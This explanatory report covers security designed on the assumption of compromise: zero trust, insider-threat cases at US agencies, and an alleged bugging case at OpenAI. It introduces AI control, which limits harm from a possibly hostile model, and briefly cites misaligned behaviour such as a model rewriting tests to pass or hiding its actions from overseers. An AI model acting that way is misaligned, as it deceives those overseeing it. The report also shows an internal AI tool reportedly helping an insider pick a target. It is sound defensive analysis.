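# Designing AI security on the assumption of compromise

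## What it means to assume compromise

Assuming compromise means designing a system as if part of it were already under hostile control. Security engineers also call this rule "assume breach". It concerns what an attacker can do once a defence such as a firewall, password or background check has failed. The rule comes from the defence of office and government computer networks. AI developers and their advisers now apply it to outside intruders, employees who have turned against the company, and the AI model itself.

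### What one stolen password opens

Suppose an intruder has the password of an employee in a company's human resources department. The company keeps customer records, product source code and backups of everything, none of which the employee needs for the job.

In a network guarded only at its edge, a firewall filters traffic between the company and the internet. It stops strangers, but an intruder with a correct password can get in from any laptop. Machines inside accept connections from one another because they share a network, so the intruder can list them, find one that an administrator uses, and record the administrator's keystrokes to get a far more powerful password. That password gives access to the customer records, the source code and the backups. Engineers call this spread from machine to machine "lateral movement".

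The second network follows two further rules. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its current task needs. Segmentation means dividing a system so that control of one part does not give control of the others. When the intruder types the same password on this network, the login fails because the system also checks the device and does not recognise it. A better-prepared intruder might take over the employee's own laptop and log in from there. That intruder can open the employee database, since people in human resources need it. The source code and the backups are in other segments, which this account has no permission to reach. Trying to reach them sets off an alarm, because it is unusual behaviour for a personnel officer.

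The US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, compares older networks with zero trust networks in *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021). In a zero trust network, an attacker who holds both a user's password and device still gets something, but the damage is limited. The paper also covers a supplier's product that carries hidden malicious code into the network. In an older network everyone trusts the product because it is inside, but in a zero trust network it can connect only to approved addresses, so its attempt to contact the attacker's server will probably fail.

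The employee database is still exposed, though. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges, with almost the same example, that an attacker with a personnel officer's credentials and computer, or a personnel officer who has turned against the organization, may still get at the employee records. It adds that attackers will target the accounts whose ordinary access covers what they want. Least privilege reduces what an attacker can gain from most accounts, but a few remain very valuable to steal.

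Software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in for attackers, for the first time in 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which summarises the telecom company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. The shares were 31% and 13%, according to TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords*. Checking the employee's device does nothing against someone who enters through a flaw in a server. Least privilege and segmentation limit that attacker in the same way as they limit a password thief, and much of their appeal is that defenders do not have to guess the route of entry.

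### From the guarded edge to zero trust

Guarding the edge of an organisation's internal network made sense while its staff, computers and data were all inside. Remote work and cloud computing blurred that edge, and in 2004 a group of security specialists called the Jericho Forum began arguing that organisations should stop relying on it.

Six years later, *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, introduced the name that stuck, "zero trust". Its title comes from an old saying in the trade that a network should resemble an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. The report's main example is an insider, Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to credit bureaus and so had their clients' passwords. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He programmed a laptop to download the reports automatically, and the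 thefts went on for about two years after he left the job in 2000. They affected some 30,000 people and cost at least $2.7 million. A customer, Ford Motor Credit, noticed the thefts, partly from reading its bills, but the bureaus never did. A stronger firewall would not have stopped the thefts, because the passwords were genuine.

Kindervag called his remedy zero trust, a security approach in which no user, device or program is trusted on the basis of its network location. He asked organisations to treat all traffic as a threat until they had verified it, strictly enforce least privilege, and inspect and log everything, including internal traffic.

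Three months later Debora Plunkett, who ran the NSA directorate responsible for protecting national security networks, told a conference that the agency had to build systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, wrote that this was not a new idea. Good engineers had long worked that way, but it was new for the NSA to say so publicly about its own networks.

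The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles background checks for much of the federal government, was also breached. Krebs on Security (2016) gives a timeline drawn from a congressional investigation. In March 2014 a government response team told OPM that data was leaving its network. Officials decided to watch the intruder for a while to learn what they could. On 7 May, while they watched, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed a back door. On 27 May OPM expelled the first intruder in an operation it named the "Big Bang" and believed it had dealt with the problem. The second intruder stayed, took the background-check files that summer and 4.2 million personnel records in December, and began taking fingerprints the following March. OPM found the first sign of this intruder on 15 April 2015. By then the stolen data included background files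 on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Security Affairs reported that the attackers had also moved from OPM into the Department of the Interior's network.

The investigators concluded that a second login factor, such as a code or card besides the password, would have cut off the intruder's continued access. That finding is about keeping intruders out. The "Big Bang" is more relevant to assuming compromise, because OPM's officials took the removal of one intruder as evidence that there was no other. If they had continued to assume the network was compromised, they would have kept looking. They might still not have found anything, because they had poor visibility into their own network traffic.

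*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a House Oversight Committee report, called the breach preventable and recommended that federal agencies reorganise their security around zero trust. Borchert, who co-wrote the guidance that followed, told Breaking Defense that incidents such as the OPM breach had convinced him the change was inevitable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, published the guidance in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. In 2021, a presidential order required federal agencies to adopt zero trust.

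### The NIST tenets

SP 800-207, by Rose and colleagues, defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Each request goes to a decision point, which weighs who is asking, from what device, for what resource, and whether the request fits earlier behaviour. An enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. SP 800-207 compares the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone in the boarding area is trusted because they have passed the security checkpoint. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to each resource to make the area of shared trust behind it as small as possible.

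Of their seven tenets, four carry over most directly to AI systems:

- A place inside the network confers no trust.
- The organisation grants access for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs, and permission for one resource does not extend to another.
- No device or program is trustworthy in itself, so the organisation keeps checking the condition of all of them.
- The organisation collects as much information as it can about traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its defences.

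Rose and colleagues apply these rules to "subjects", a word they chose because it covers programs as well as people. In its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), NSA likewise tells organisations to treat every "non-person entity" as untrusted. The doctrine therefore already covers AI models.

The decision point is a weak spot in the design. An administrator who can rewrite its rules, or an attacker who controls that administrator's account, can grant access to any resource. Rose and colleagues say organisations must therefore log and audit every change to the rules. This will reveal an abuse, though perhaps only after it has happened.

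### Chance and harm

A simple formula shows where the rule does its work:

expected loss = chance of compromise × harm if it happens

Suppose a company has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year and would lose $100 million if it were. Its expected loss is $5 million a year. If the company segments its network so that an intruder can do only a tenth of the damage, the loss from a compromise falls to $10 million and the expected annual loss to $500,000, even though the chance of compromise is still 5%.

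The company could also reduce the expected loss to $500,000 by cutting the chance of compromise to 0.5% and leaving the harm unchanged. But that chance is hard to estimate reliably because it depends on people the company has never met and on software flaws that nobody has yet reported. Limiting the harm is worth most when the owner has underestimated the chance. If the true chance is 20%, the expected loss is $20 million a year without segmentation and $2 million with it, so segmentation saves $18 million a year instead of the estimated $4.5 million.

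The harm is also easier to test. A company can give friendly attackers (a "red team") a foothold inside and see how far they get. In one such exercise in 2023, a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went unnoticed inside a federal agency for five months and found weak segmentation, among other faults, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*.

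CISA published a more instructive pair of tests in August 2026. Its teams attacked two operators of critical infrastructure at the same time. One never noticed, while the other isolated the affected machines within minutes, forcing CISA to restart from inside the network as an "assumed-breach" exercise, according to GRC Report. That operator's defenders then caught some of what followed, but CISA still took full control of both organisations' internal networks and got into their cloud systems (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). Two organisations are a very small sample, but the second contained the initial attack and still lost control of its network when the test restarted from inside, which is the situation that assuming compromise is meant to address.

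The arithmetic has limits. A firm that a single $100 million loss would bankrupt should pay more to limit the harm than the formula suggests, because it may not survive long enough for its losses to average out to $5 million a year. The 90% is as much a guess as the 5% until somebody tests it. Two safeguards that each stop nine attacks in ten will together stop ninety-nine in a hundred only if they fail independently, and they may not.

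### A rule for design

Assuming compromise does not mean believing that anyone is guilty. The company in the example expects a compromise in only one year out of twenty, but it designs its security for that year. The rule covers every account, including the chief executive's, so it does not single anyone out.

Some people hear the assumption of compromise as an accusation. Infosecurity Magazine's *US House Recommends 'Zero-Trust' Model for Insider Data Access* described the proposal made after the OPM breach as treating government employees as just as big a threat as foreign attackers. The magazine quotes the committee as saying that users inside a network "are no more trustworthy than users outside", which means that being on the network proves little about a user. As far as the record shows, the contractor whose credentials the attackers used to get into OPM's network was a victim. Limits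 on access can also protect staff from their own lapses. Kindervag mentions State Department employees who lost their jobs for looking up presidential candidates' passport files, one of them out of "idle curiosity".

The fairer complaint is that assuming compromise is burdensome. The US defence department's zero-trust strategy contains 152 activities, according to the NSA primer. In its 2021 guidance, NSA warned that administrators may tire of denying access by default and always assuming a breach is under way, and that the benefits shrink if they do. Rose and colleagues observe that an agency could cut a resource off from the network, but that in most cases this would be disproportionate and could stop people from doing their work. Organisations have to accept some risk and should reserve the strictest measures for places where a compromise would do the most harm.

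### The families of safeguard

Six families of safeguard recur in the AI cases. Most of them act on the harm.

| Family | What it does | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Examines people before they receive access, and sometimes again afterwards | The chance of compromise |
| Least privilege | Gives each person or program only the access its current task needs; segmentation keeps the parts separate | The harm one account can do |
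| Two-person approval | Makes a sensitive action depend on the consent of two authorised parties | The harm one account can do |
| Monitoring | Records activity and looks for signs of attack, so that defenders can step in | The time an attacker has |
| Hard limits | Make some actions impossible or slow for everyone, whatever their permissions | The worst possible harm |
| Recovery | Restores systems, replaces stolen passwords and keys, and removes the attacker | The harm that lasts |

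The families work best in combination, as the exposed employee database shows. Least privilege cannot keep the personnel officer out of the database, because the job requires access, but the company can require a second person's approval before anyone exports all of it. The company can also set an outbound bandwidth limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected area in a given time. If the database holds 100 gigabytes and the cap is one gigabyte a day, removing a complete copy takes 100 days. The cap only slows the theft, so the company also needs monitoring to catch the thief during that time.

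Recovery is weakest against exfiltration, the moving of protected data out of a system without permission. A backup can restore data an attacker has deleted, but the victim can't take back data an attacker has copied. In *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from the Office of the US Director of National Intelligence, former CIA director Michael Hayden says "There's no fixing it" about the theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which he says will stay useful to China until the people in them grow old.

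### The terms of the AI cases

An insider is anyone or anything that can do harm through access it was properly given. An outsider is an attacker who was not given access and must break in or steal it. Someone who steals a password is an outsider with an insider's permissions, so many safeguards work against both. Vetting is the exception, because it may catch a dishonest applicant but does nothing about an honest employee whose laptop someone else controls.

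AI companies most fear losing their model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Like the theft of the OPM records, the theft of weights cannot be undone. The thief can run the model without paying to train it and can try to remove any restraints the developer built in.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It may read files, run programs, search the web or send messages, and it needs accounts and permissions to do so, much as an employee does. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to stop a program from reaching anything outside it. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 about software agents that manage security. They said that how such agents should prove their identity was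 an open issue, and that an attacker might trick an agent that was not itself malicious into doing something the attacker had no permission to do.

Even without an outside attacker, a model can be misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intended. The difference can be small, as when a model is told to make a program pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead, or serious, as when a model hides what it is doing from the people in charge of it. Developers cannot confirm that a model is safe just by reading its weights, because its behaviour comes from training and not from instructions written line by line.

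Some researchers treat the model itself as a component that may already be hostile. They use the term AI control for safeguards meant to limit harm from a model even if it is trying to cause it. Alignment research tries to make a model less likely to act against its users by giving it the right goals, while AI control mostly limits the harm it could do, by narrowing its permissions, requiring a second party to approve risky steps, and monitoring what it does. A developer can adopt all of these safeguards without believing that its model is misaligned, just as a company can segment its network without suspecting any of its employees.

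## The US government's insider-threat programme

The US government's rules on insider threats assume that some employees who passed their background checks have become threats, or will. Kelly (2025), in *Control & Computer Security*, says four million people are cleared to see classified information. Kelly, a retired FBI agent speaking at a conference on AI control, said that a large organisation with high-risk work must assume that its vetting has failed somewhere and that an insider is already there. Otherwise it is "waiting for something to happen". Since 2011, every agency that uses classified computer networks has had to run a programme based on that assumption. Four cases illustrate the threat. Two insiders spied for foreign governments for many years, and two others leaked enormous numbers of files within months.

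### Two spies who passed the checks

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence three years later. He stopped and restarted twice, and the FBI arrested him in February 2001, more than 20 years after his first delivery. For much of his career he worked in the FBI's Soviet counterintelligence units, which were responsible for catching spies like him. He gave Moscow US strategies for nuclear war and the identities of dozens of informants, at least three of whom the Soviets executed.

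The FBI's internal security rested on trust, according to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). In his 25 years at the FBI, Hanssen never took a lie-detector test or filled in a detailed financial disclosure form, and the FBI repeated his background check only once. He deposited Soviet cash in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He also searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The computer system could record such searches, but FBI staff looked at the records only after someone had alleged wrongdoing.

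The FBI had warnings about Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser, and the supervisor dismissed it. Years later the bureau's technicians found password-breaking software on Hanssen's computer. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and the bureau took no action against him. The bureau had no central place for reports of this kind, so nobody compared them.

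Like the OPM officials who expelled one intruder and stopped looking, the FBI was too ready to believe that no spy had infiltrated it. In 1987 an FBI task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau, although it had not worked out how the Soviets had identified the FBI's two best sources. In the 1990s the FBI spent years investigating a CIA officer for crimes Hanssen had committed, without opening even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own staff. It later exonerated the officer. The inspector general recommended a permanent unit that would ask every day whether there was evidence of a spy in the bureau. By 2007 the FBI had improved its security but still had work to do, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

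Tighter checks might well have worked on Hanssen, who told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. They did not work on Ana Montes. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, and she was already its agent when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) the following year. She spied there for 16 years, until her arrest in September 2001.

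The DoD Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) reports that Ana Montes passed her initial investigation, two reinvestigations and a polygraph. In 1991 she admitted that she had lied on her application to the DIA. Reviewers still had some concern about her honesty, but the lie was six years old and she kept her access. In 1996 a colleague reported his suspicions about her. A DIA agent interviewed her but could not substantiate them, and the next reinvestigation found nothing of concern.

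Hanssen told investigators that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. Disclosure would have revealed little about Montes, who spied out of conviction and said she would have refused payment. A draft standard for AI data centres now sets tiers of vetting, but vetting can only examine past conduct that left some trace. Hanssen had not yet started spying when the FBI hired him, and Montes had hidden what she had already done.

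The DIA's controls affected how Montes worked. Guards searched bags at random, so she never took a classified document out of the building. She memorised the contents and, according to CBS News' *Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba*, typed them up at night. She assumed the agency could trace her computer use, so she looked up only subjects her job covered. But she was the DIA's senior Cuba analyst, and her job covered the information Cuba wanted. Least privilege could not keep her away from that information, just as it could not keep the personnel officer away from the employee database.

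### The order and the policy

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in early 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. Manning's clearance gave access to a network on which the government shared far more secret material than one analyst needed. No foreign government was paying Manning, so a background check could not have found such a link. The army arrested Manning in May 2010, but only because a hacker Manning had confided in online went to the authorities.

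President Barack Obama responded in October 2011 by issuing *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011). According to Dark Reading's *Executive order is designed to secure information sharing*, some agencies had already restricted removable storage devices by then. The order has two aims that are in tension, which are to give authorised users around the world immediate access to classified information and to keep that information safe. It requires agency heads to appoint a senior official responsible for both aims, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, assess their own compliance, and allow outside officials to assess it too. A task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence had a year to write minimum standards.

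The standards came out in November 2012 with a presidential memorandum, the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). The *National Insider Threat Policy* itself gave agencies 180 days to set up their programmes, which have four main parts:

- A senior official answers for the programme and reports to the agency head every year on its progress, its resources and the remaining risks.
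- The programme must be able to monitor what users do on all classified networks. Employees sign an agreement accepting that the agency may monitor them and use the results against them.
- Security, counterintelligence, computing and personnel departments give the programme their records, including polygraph reports, foreign travel, financial disclosures, payroll, disciplinary files, print logs and unauthorised use of removable media.
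- A central team reviews possible threats, documents each one, and refers serious cases to investigators or the police.

Pooling the records directly addresses what went wrong with Hanssen. A supervisor dismissed the cash, and Hanssen explained away the password breaker. He would have found it hard to explain the searches for his own address, but nobody was checking them. An analyst who saw all three together would have had good reason to investigate further.

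The policy defines an insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security. This includes an employee who opens a malicious attachment or takes files home to finish a report. DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a Defense Department training aid, warns that unwitting insiders can do as much harm as malicious ones. Background checks look for signs of disloyalty, such as hidden contacts or debts, so they miss employees who are loyal but careless. Limiting what employees can access works against both malicious and careless insiders. The policy describes an insider as a "person", though some researchers now propose extending such programmes to AI models.

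The National Insider Threat Task Force visits agencies to assess how far they have put the minimum standards into practice, according to its *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). The guide adds that the rules cover classified information in every form, not only on computers. These assessments can establish that an agency has the required official, monitoring and training, but not how many spies it has missed. Kelly said he did not think anybody knew whether the US government is good at stopping insiders, because there is no measuring stick. CISA reissued its own guide with new case studies in September 2026, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*.

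### Snowden and the NSA's repairs

If the policy took effect on the day of the memorandum, the agencies' 180-day deadline fell in May 2013, the month Edward Snowden finished copying files from the NSA. By the government's count, Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had taken about 1.5 million documents since the previous August. As a system administrator, he maintained computers and could reach far more of them than ordinary users could. According to the security company Sophos, he also persuaded colleagues to give him their login details, which Snowden has denied. The NSA began fixing its security only in June 2013, when the disclosures appeared.

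The NSA drew up 40 measures under the name "Secure the Net" and two years later told Congress that it had completed 34. Congress asked for an audit, and in August 2016 the DoD Inspector General reported on the seven measures that the auditors thought mattered most for controlling privileged users, people with administrators' powers. The NSA had carried out two of them effectively: it had sorted administrators into tiers with different powers, and had counted them. It had partly carried out two more, two-person control and a stronger login for administrators. It had failed to monitor everything privileged users did, to reduce their number, and to reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes a comment that the last two measures concerned the kind of access Snowden had.

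Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that they could no longer produce. They withdrew the privileges of many users and made them reapply, then treated the resulting number as a reduction, although they had no reliable earlier figure to compare it with. After that, the number rose steadily. The same happened with the people allowed to use removable media.

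Two-person approval seems best suited to stopping a rogue administrator, because it forces a lone insider to find a partner. If one employee in 10,000 is hostile and the agency pairs people at random, the chance that both members of a pair are hostile is about one in 100 million. The real protection is weaker, because a hostile employee only needs a colleague who is too busy or trusting to check the request. Anyone who would lend an administrator a password would probably approve the administrator's request as well.

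The protection from a two-person rule also depends on what the second person has to approve. The NSA rule that the auditors examined governed entry to data centres and machine rooms. Such a rule keeps an administrator from being alone with the servers, but by itself it doesn't stop one from copying files over the network from a desk. The NSA applied the rule loosely even in those rooms, and the auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. According to Sophos, the NSA's own inspector general reported in March 2018 that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access.

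NSA managers replied that they had acted fast in an emergency, that no measure could eliminate the risk, and that their progress was "a good news story". The auditors accepted the first two points, but they objected that the NSA had declared measures complete without first deciding how to judge whether they were. Security has since improved in some respects. Kelly said in 2025 that borrowing a password would no longer work, because every classified network now requires a second proof of identity.

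### One hostile employee in 10,000

Monitoring faces a difficulty that better software can reduce but not remove. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, one of them hostile, and a detector that catches 95% of hostile employees and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

expected true alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

expected false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The detector raises about 100 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged employee has less than a 1% chance of being hostile. Even a good detector has this problem, because honest employees are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the single spy does. For a flag to be correct half the time, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest employee in 10,000. Applied once to Kelly's four million clearance holders, with the same share of them hostile, it would catch 380 spies, miss 20 and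 flag almost 40,000 innocent people.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of hostile employees. The 95% is probably too high for someone like Montes, who kept her searches within her job because she expected the agency to check. But some signals are much stronger evidence than the example assumes. Hanssen also searched for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, which few honest FBI agents had reason to look up.

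A flag with a 1% chance of being right is still useful if it leads only to a quiet check of the records, since it cuts the list from 10,000 people to about 100. It does great damage if managers treat it as a finding of guilt. In the 1990s the FBI's leaders turned down random polygraphs, largely for fear of false positives. Their arithmetic was sound, but it was a reason to distrust the result of a test rather than to avoid testing altogether. They also gave up any deterrence the tests would have provided. Even without random polygraphs, the bureau built a case against an innocent CIA officer.

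Limits on access avoid the problem, because nobody has to identify the spy first. If only 20 of the 10,000 employees can open a file, the other 9,980 cannot steal it through their own accounts, whatever their loyalties. The limits also make the detector much better. Suppose that the file leaks, and that investigators are sure one of those 20 took it:

| | 10,000 people had access | 20 people had access |
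|---|---|---|
| Expected true alarms | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected false alarms | About 100 | 0.19 |
| Chance that a flagged person is the thief | Under 1% | 83% |

The FBI's task force of the 1980s was in a worse position than the one described in the left-hand column. It could not establish who had had access to the files on the two lost sources, because the bureau kept poor track of documents and employees ignored the "need to know" rule, under which people see only what their work requires. The task force therefore investigated none of the employees who knew about the sources. Hanssen had once spent hours reading Soviet espionage files in an unmonitored room, while assigned to a squad that did not need them.

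Access limits are least effective against people who need secret information for their ordinary work. Capping how much they can take reduces the volume of a leak more than the harm it does. Montes could take only what she could remember, far less than the 1.5 million documents Snowden took in nine months, yet CBS News describes her case as one of the most damaging in US history.

### Privacy, morale and cost

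The programme collects intimate information about people who have mostly done nothing wrong. An employee's file can combine their finances, travel, foreign friends, polygraph results and disciplinary record with a log of their computer activity. To protect employees, the policy requires agencies to consult lawyers and civil liberties officials, tell employees that they are subject to monitoring, and restrict the records to insider-threat staff who need them. These rules limit misuse by honest officials. They are less reassuring about theft, since intruders took similar background files from OPM in 2014. The small team that can see everyone's records is also an attractive target for recruitment, so the agency has to assume compromise within that team too.

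Whistleblowers have a particular reason to worry, because an employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing may look much like one gathering secrets to sell. The order forbids agencies from using the programme to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Those include complaints to an inspector general but not giving classified files to the press, as Manning and Snowden did, though many people regard both as whistleblowers.

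Constant suspicion could also damage the goodwill that the programme depends on. DISA lists reluctance to turn in a co-worker among the reasons why insiders escape notice. The usual reply is that a rule that applies to everyone implies no suspicion of any one person. This is a good argument for access limits and bag searches, but it is weaker for measures that single people out. Kelly said that investigators may tempt a suspect with an offer to buy secrets, but that trying this on randomly chosen employees would be highly unusual, and that there are legal limits on entrapment. Fake phishing emails are routine, and he had never heard of anyone losing a job for falling for one. In both the Hanssen and Montes cases, someone close to the spy did come forward, but the warning led nowhere. These cases suggest that staff have little reason to risk coming forward if nobody follows up properly.

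Security also takes money and time, and it inconveniences staff. Kelly described working in a secure office every day of the COVID pandemic, with his phone left outside, as "brutally inconvenient". He observed that taxpayers fund government secrecy, while a start-up may have no money for a security programme. The government matches its spending to the potential harm, with more protection at each level of classification. But inconvenience weakens the controls, as employees take shortcuts to get their work done and managers approve more exceptions. The NSA told its auditors that its mission changed daily and its staff had to adapt constantly, which helps to explain why the number of privileged users rose again. The auditors recommended that the agency decide how many privileged users its work requires and keep checking the actual number against that figure.

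## The hidden recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a microphone in a room where the company's executives met. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been tried, so everything below about his conduct is allegation. But OpenAI did find a recorder, and the case shows in unusual detail how an AI company's defences performed against a threat from inside the building.

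### The charge and the court case

Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On about 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes it as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card.

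The FBI linked the design to a chatbot account belonging to Alfozan's wife, whom prosecutors have not charged. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used the account to ask for help with a continuous recorder, live listening and an encrypted card. The user also wanted the USB connection to carry only power, presumably so the television would not detect a new device. Later requests mentioned a second and a third unit.

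Alfozan faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The charge covers "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept speech, so an attempt is enough. Nobody has established that the recorder captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files. The complaint gives no motive, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

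Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying for anyone, although officials announcing the arrest spoke of foreign threats. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports. They also said the Saudi government had booked him a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

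On 24 November Tse changed his mind and granted release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. The defence had told him that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to put up half the bond and three friends would guarantee the rest. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) that the terms confine him to his home in northern California with an ankle monitor, and that his trial is due to begin in January 2027.

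The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gives the hearing date as 3 December. His lawyer says he has complied with all the conditions of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

### What each safeguard did

Only executives and their assistants could reserve the conference room, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it. If the allegations are true, he still walked in at least twice. In zero-trust terms, OpenAI had decided who could use the room but had not enforced the decision at the door. The NSA's auditors found much the same problem when they saw unlocked server racks in rooms that were supposed to be under two-person control.

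OpenAI had cameras elsewhere in its offices but none in the room where the recorder was installed, so they did not capture the installation. The footage showed Alfozan near the room on ten different days in September, according to Gioino, or on about half a dozen occasions, according to ABC News. On 28 September, the presumed day of installation, he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. Walking past a meeting room at work is ordinary behaviour, and an alarm that went off whenever an engineer did so would be useless. The footage became informative only once OpenAI knew about the recorder and roughly when it had been installed.

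OpenAI's technical surveillance countermeasures team, whose job is to look for bugs, found the recorder while sweeping the room, according to Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. A sweep is a good example of assuming compromise, because the team can find a bug without suspecting anyone, knowing how it got in, or picking out one hostile employee from thousands of honest ones.

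The time between sweeps limits how long a bug can stay in place. If someone plants one at a random moment and the next sweep is sure to find it, then:

average time in place = time between sweeps ÷ 2

A monthly sweep would leave a bug in place for about 15 days on average, and a weekly sweep for three and a half. OpenAI's team found this one in about two days, which could reflect frequent sweeps or good luck. An insider who knows the schedule can keep a bug in place longer by planting it just after a sweep, so the timing should be unpredictable, like the bag searches that kept Ana Montes from carrying documents out of the DIA. Even finding a bug quickly may be too late if it transmits what it records. OpenAI said this one could transfer data in a way designed to evade monitoring, though neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

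OpenAI says it then used its own AI models to analyse the device and identify the employee who had planted it. The evidence in the complaint comes largely from records that already existed, including the camera footage and Alfozan's questions to an internal AI tool. Like the records of Hanssen's searches of the FBI's files, these helped only once someone had a reason to look at them, but OpenAI's sweep provided one within days.

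Between 30 September and 9 October OpenAI suspended Alfozan's network access, restricted where he could go in the office, put him on leave and took back his equipment. Yet on 5 October a camera that OpenAI had just installed in the conference room filmed him looking behind the television. Forlini calls this "a continued breakdown in security", and it may have been. But OpenAI had already removed the recorder and called in the FBI, and it was co-ordinating the timing of his dismissal with investigators. Letting a suspect return to an empty hiding place carries little risk and can produce strong evidence. Forlini does not date the individual restrictions, so the footage could show that a restriction failed or that OpenAI let him in to gather evidence.

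The same day, security staff searched a bag that Alfozan had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his identification and a second recording board. OpenAI found this second recorder because it kept watching after its first discovery, unlike the officials at OPM. Since the chatbot requests mentioned a third unit, sweeping the other rooms would also have been sensible.

### Questions to an internal AI tool

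About six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly began asking a "productivity agent", an AI tool for OpenAI's staff, which meeting rooms held six or more people, where the leadership met, and where meetings with outside partners usually took place. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. This detail comes from a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne republished as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

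Most of these facts are harmless separately. Anyone arranging a meeting needs to know how many people a room holds, and an assistant may need an executive's travel plans. But a spy can combine these facts to work out which room to bug. Without the tool, an employee would have to search calendars, floor plans and travel notes, or ask colleagues, who might wonder why an engineer wanted to know. The tool can assemble the answer in minutes without making anyone curious.

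How much such a tool extends an insider's access depends on whose permissions it uses. If it has wide access of its own and answers everyone alike, any employee can use it to learn things from documents they cannot open. Rose and colleagues saw a similar risk in software agents. The remedy is to let the tool read only what the person asking may read.

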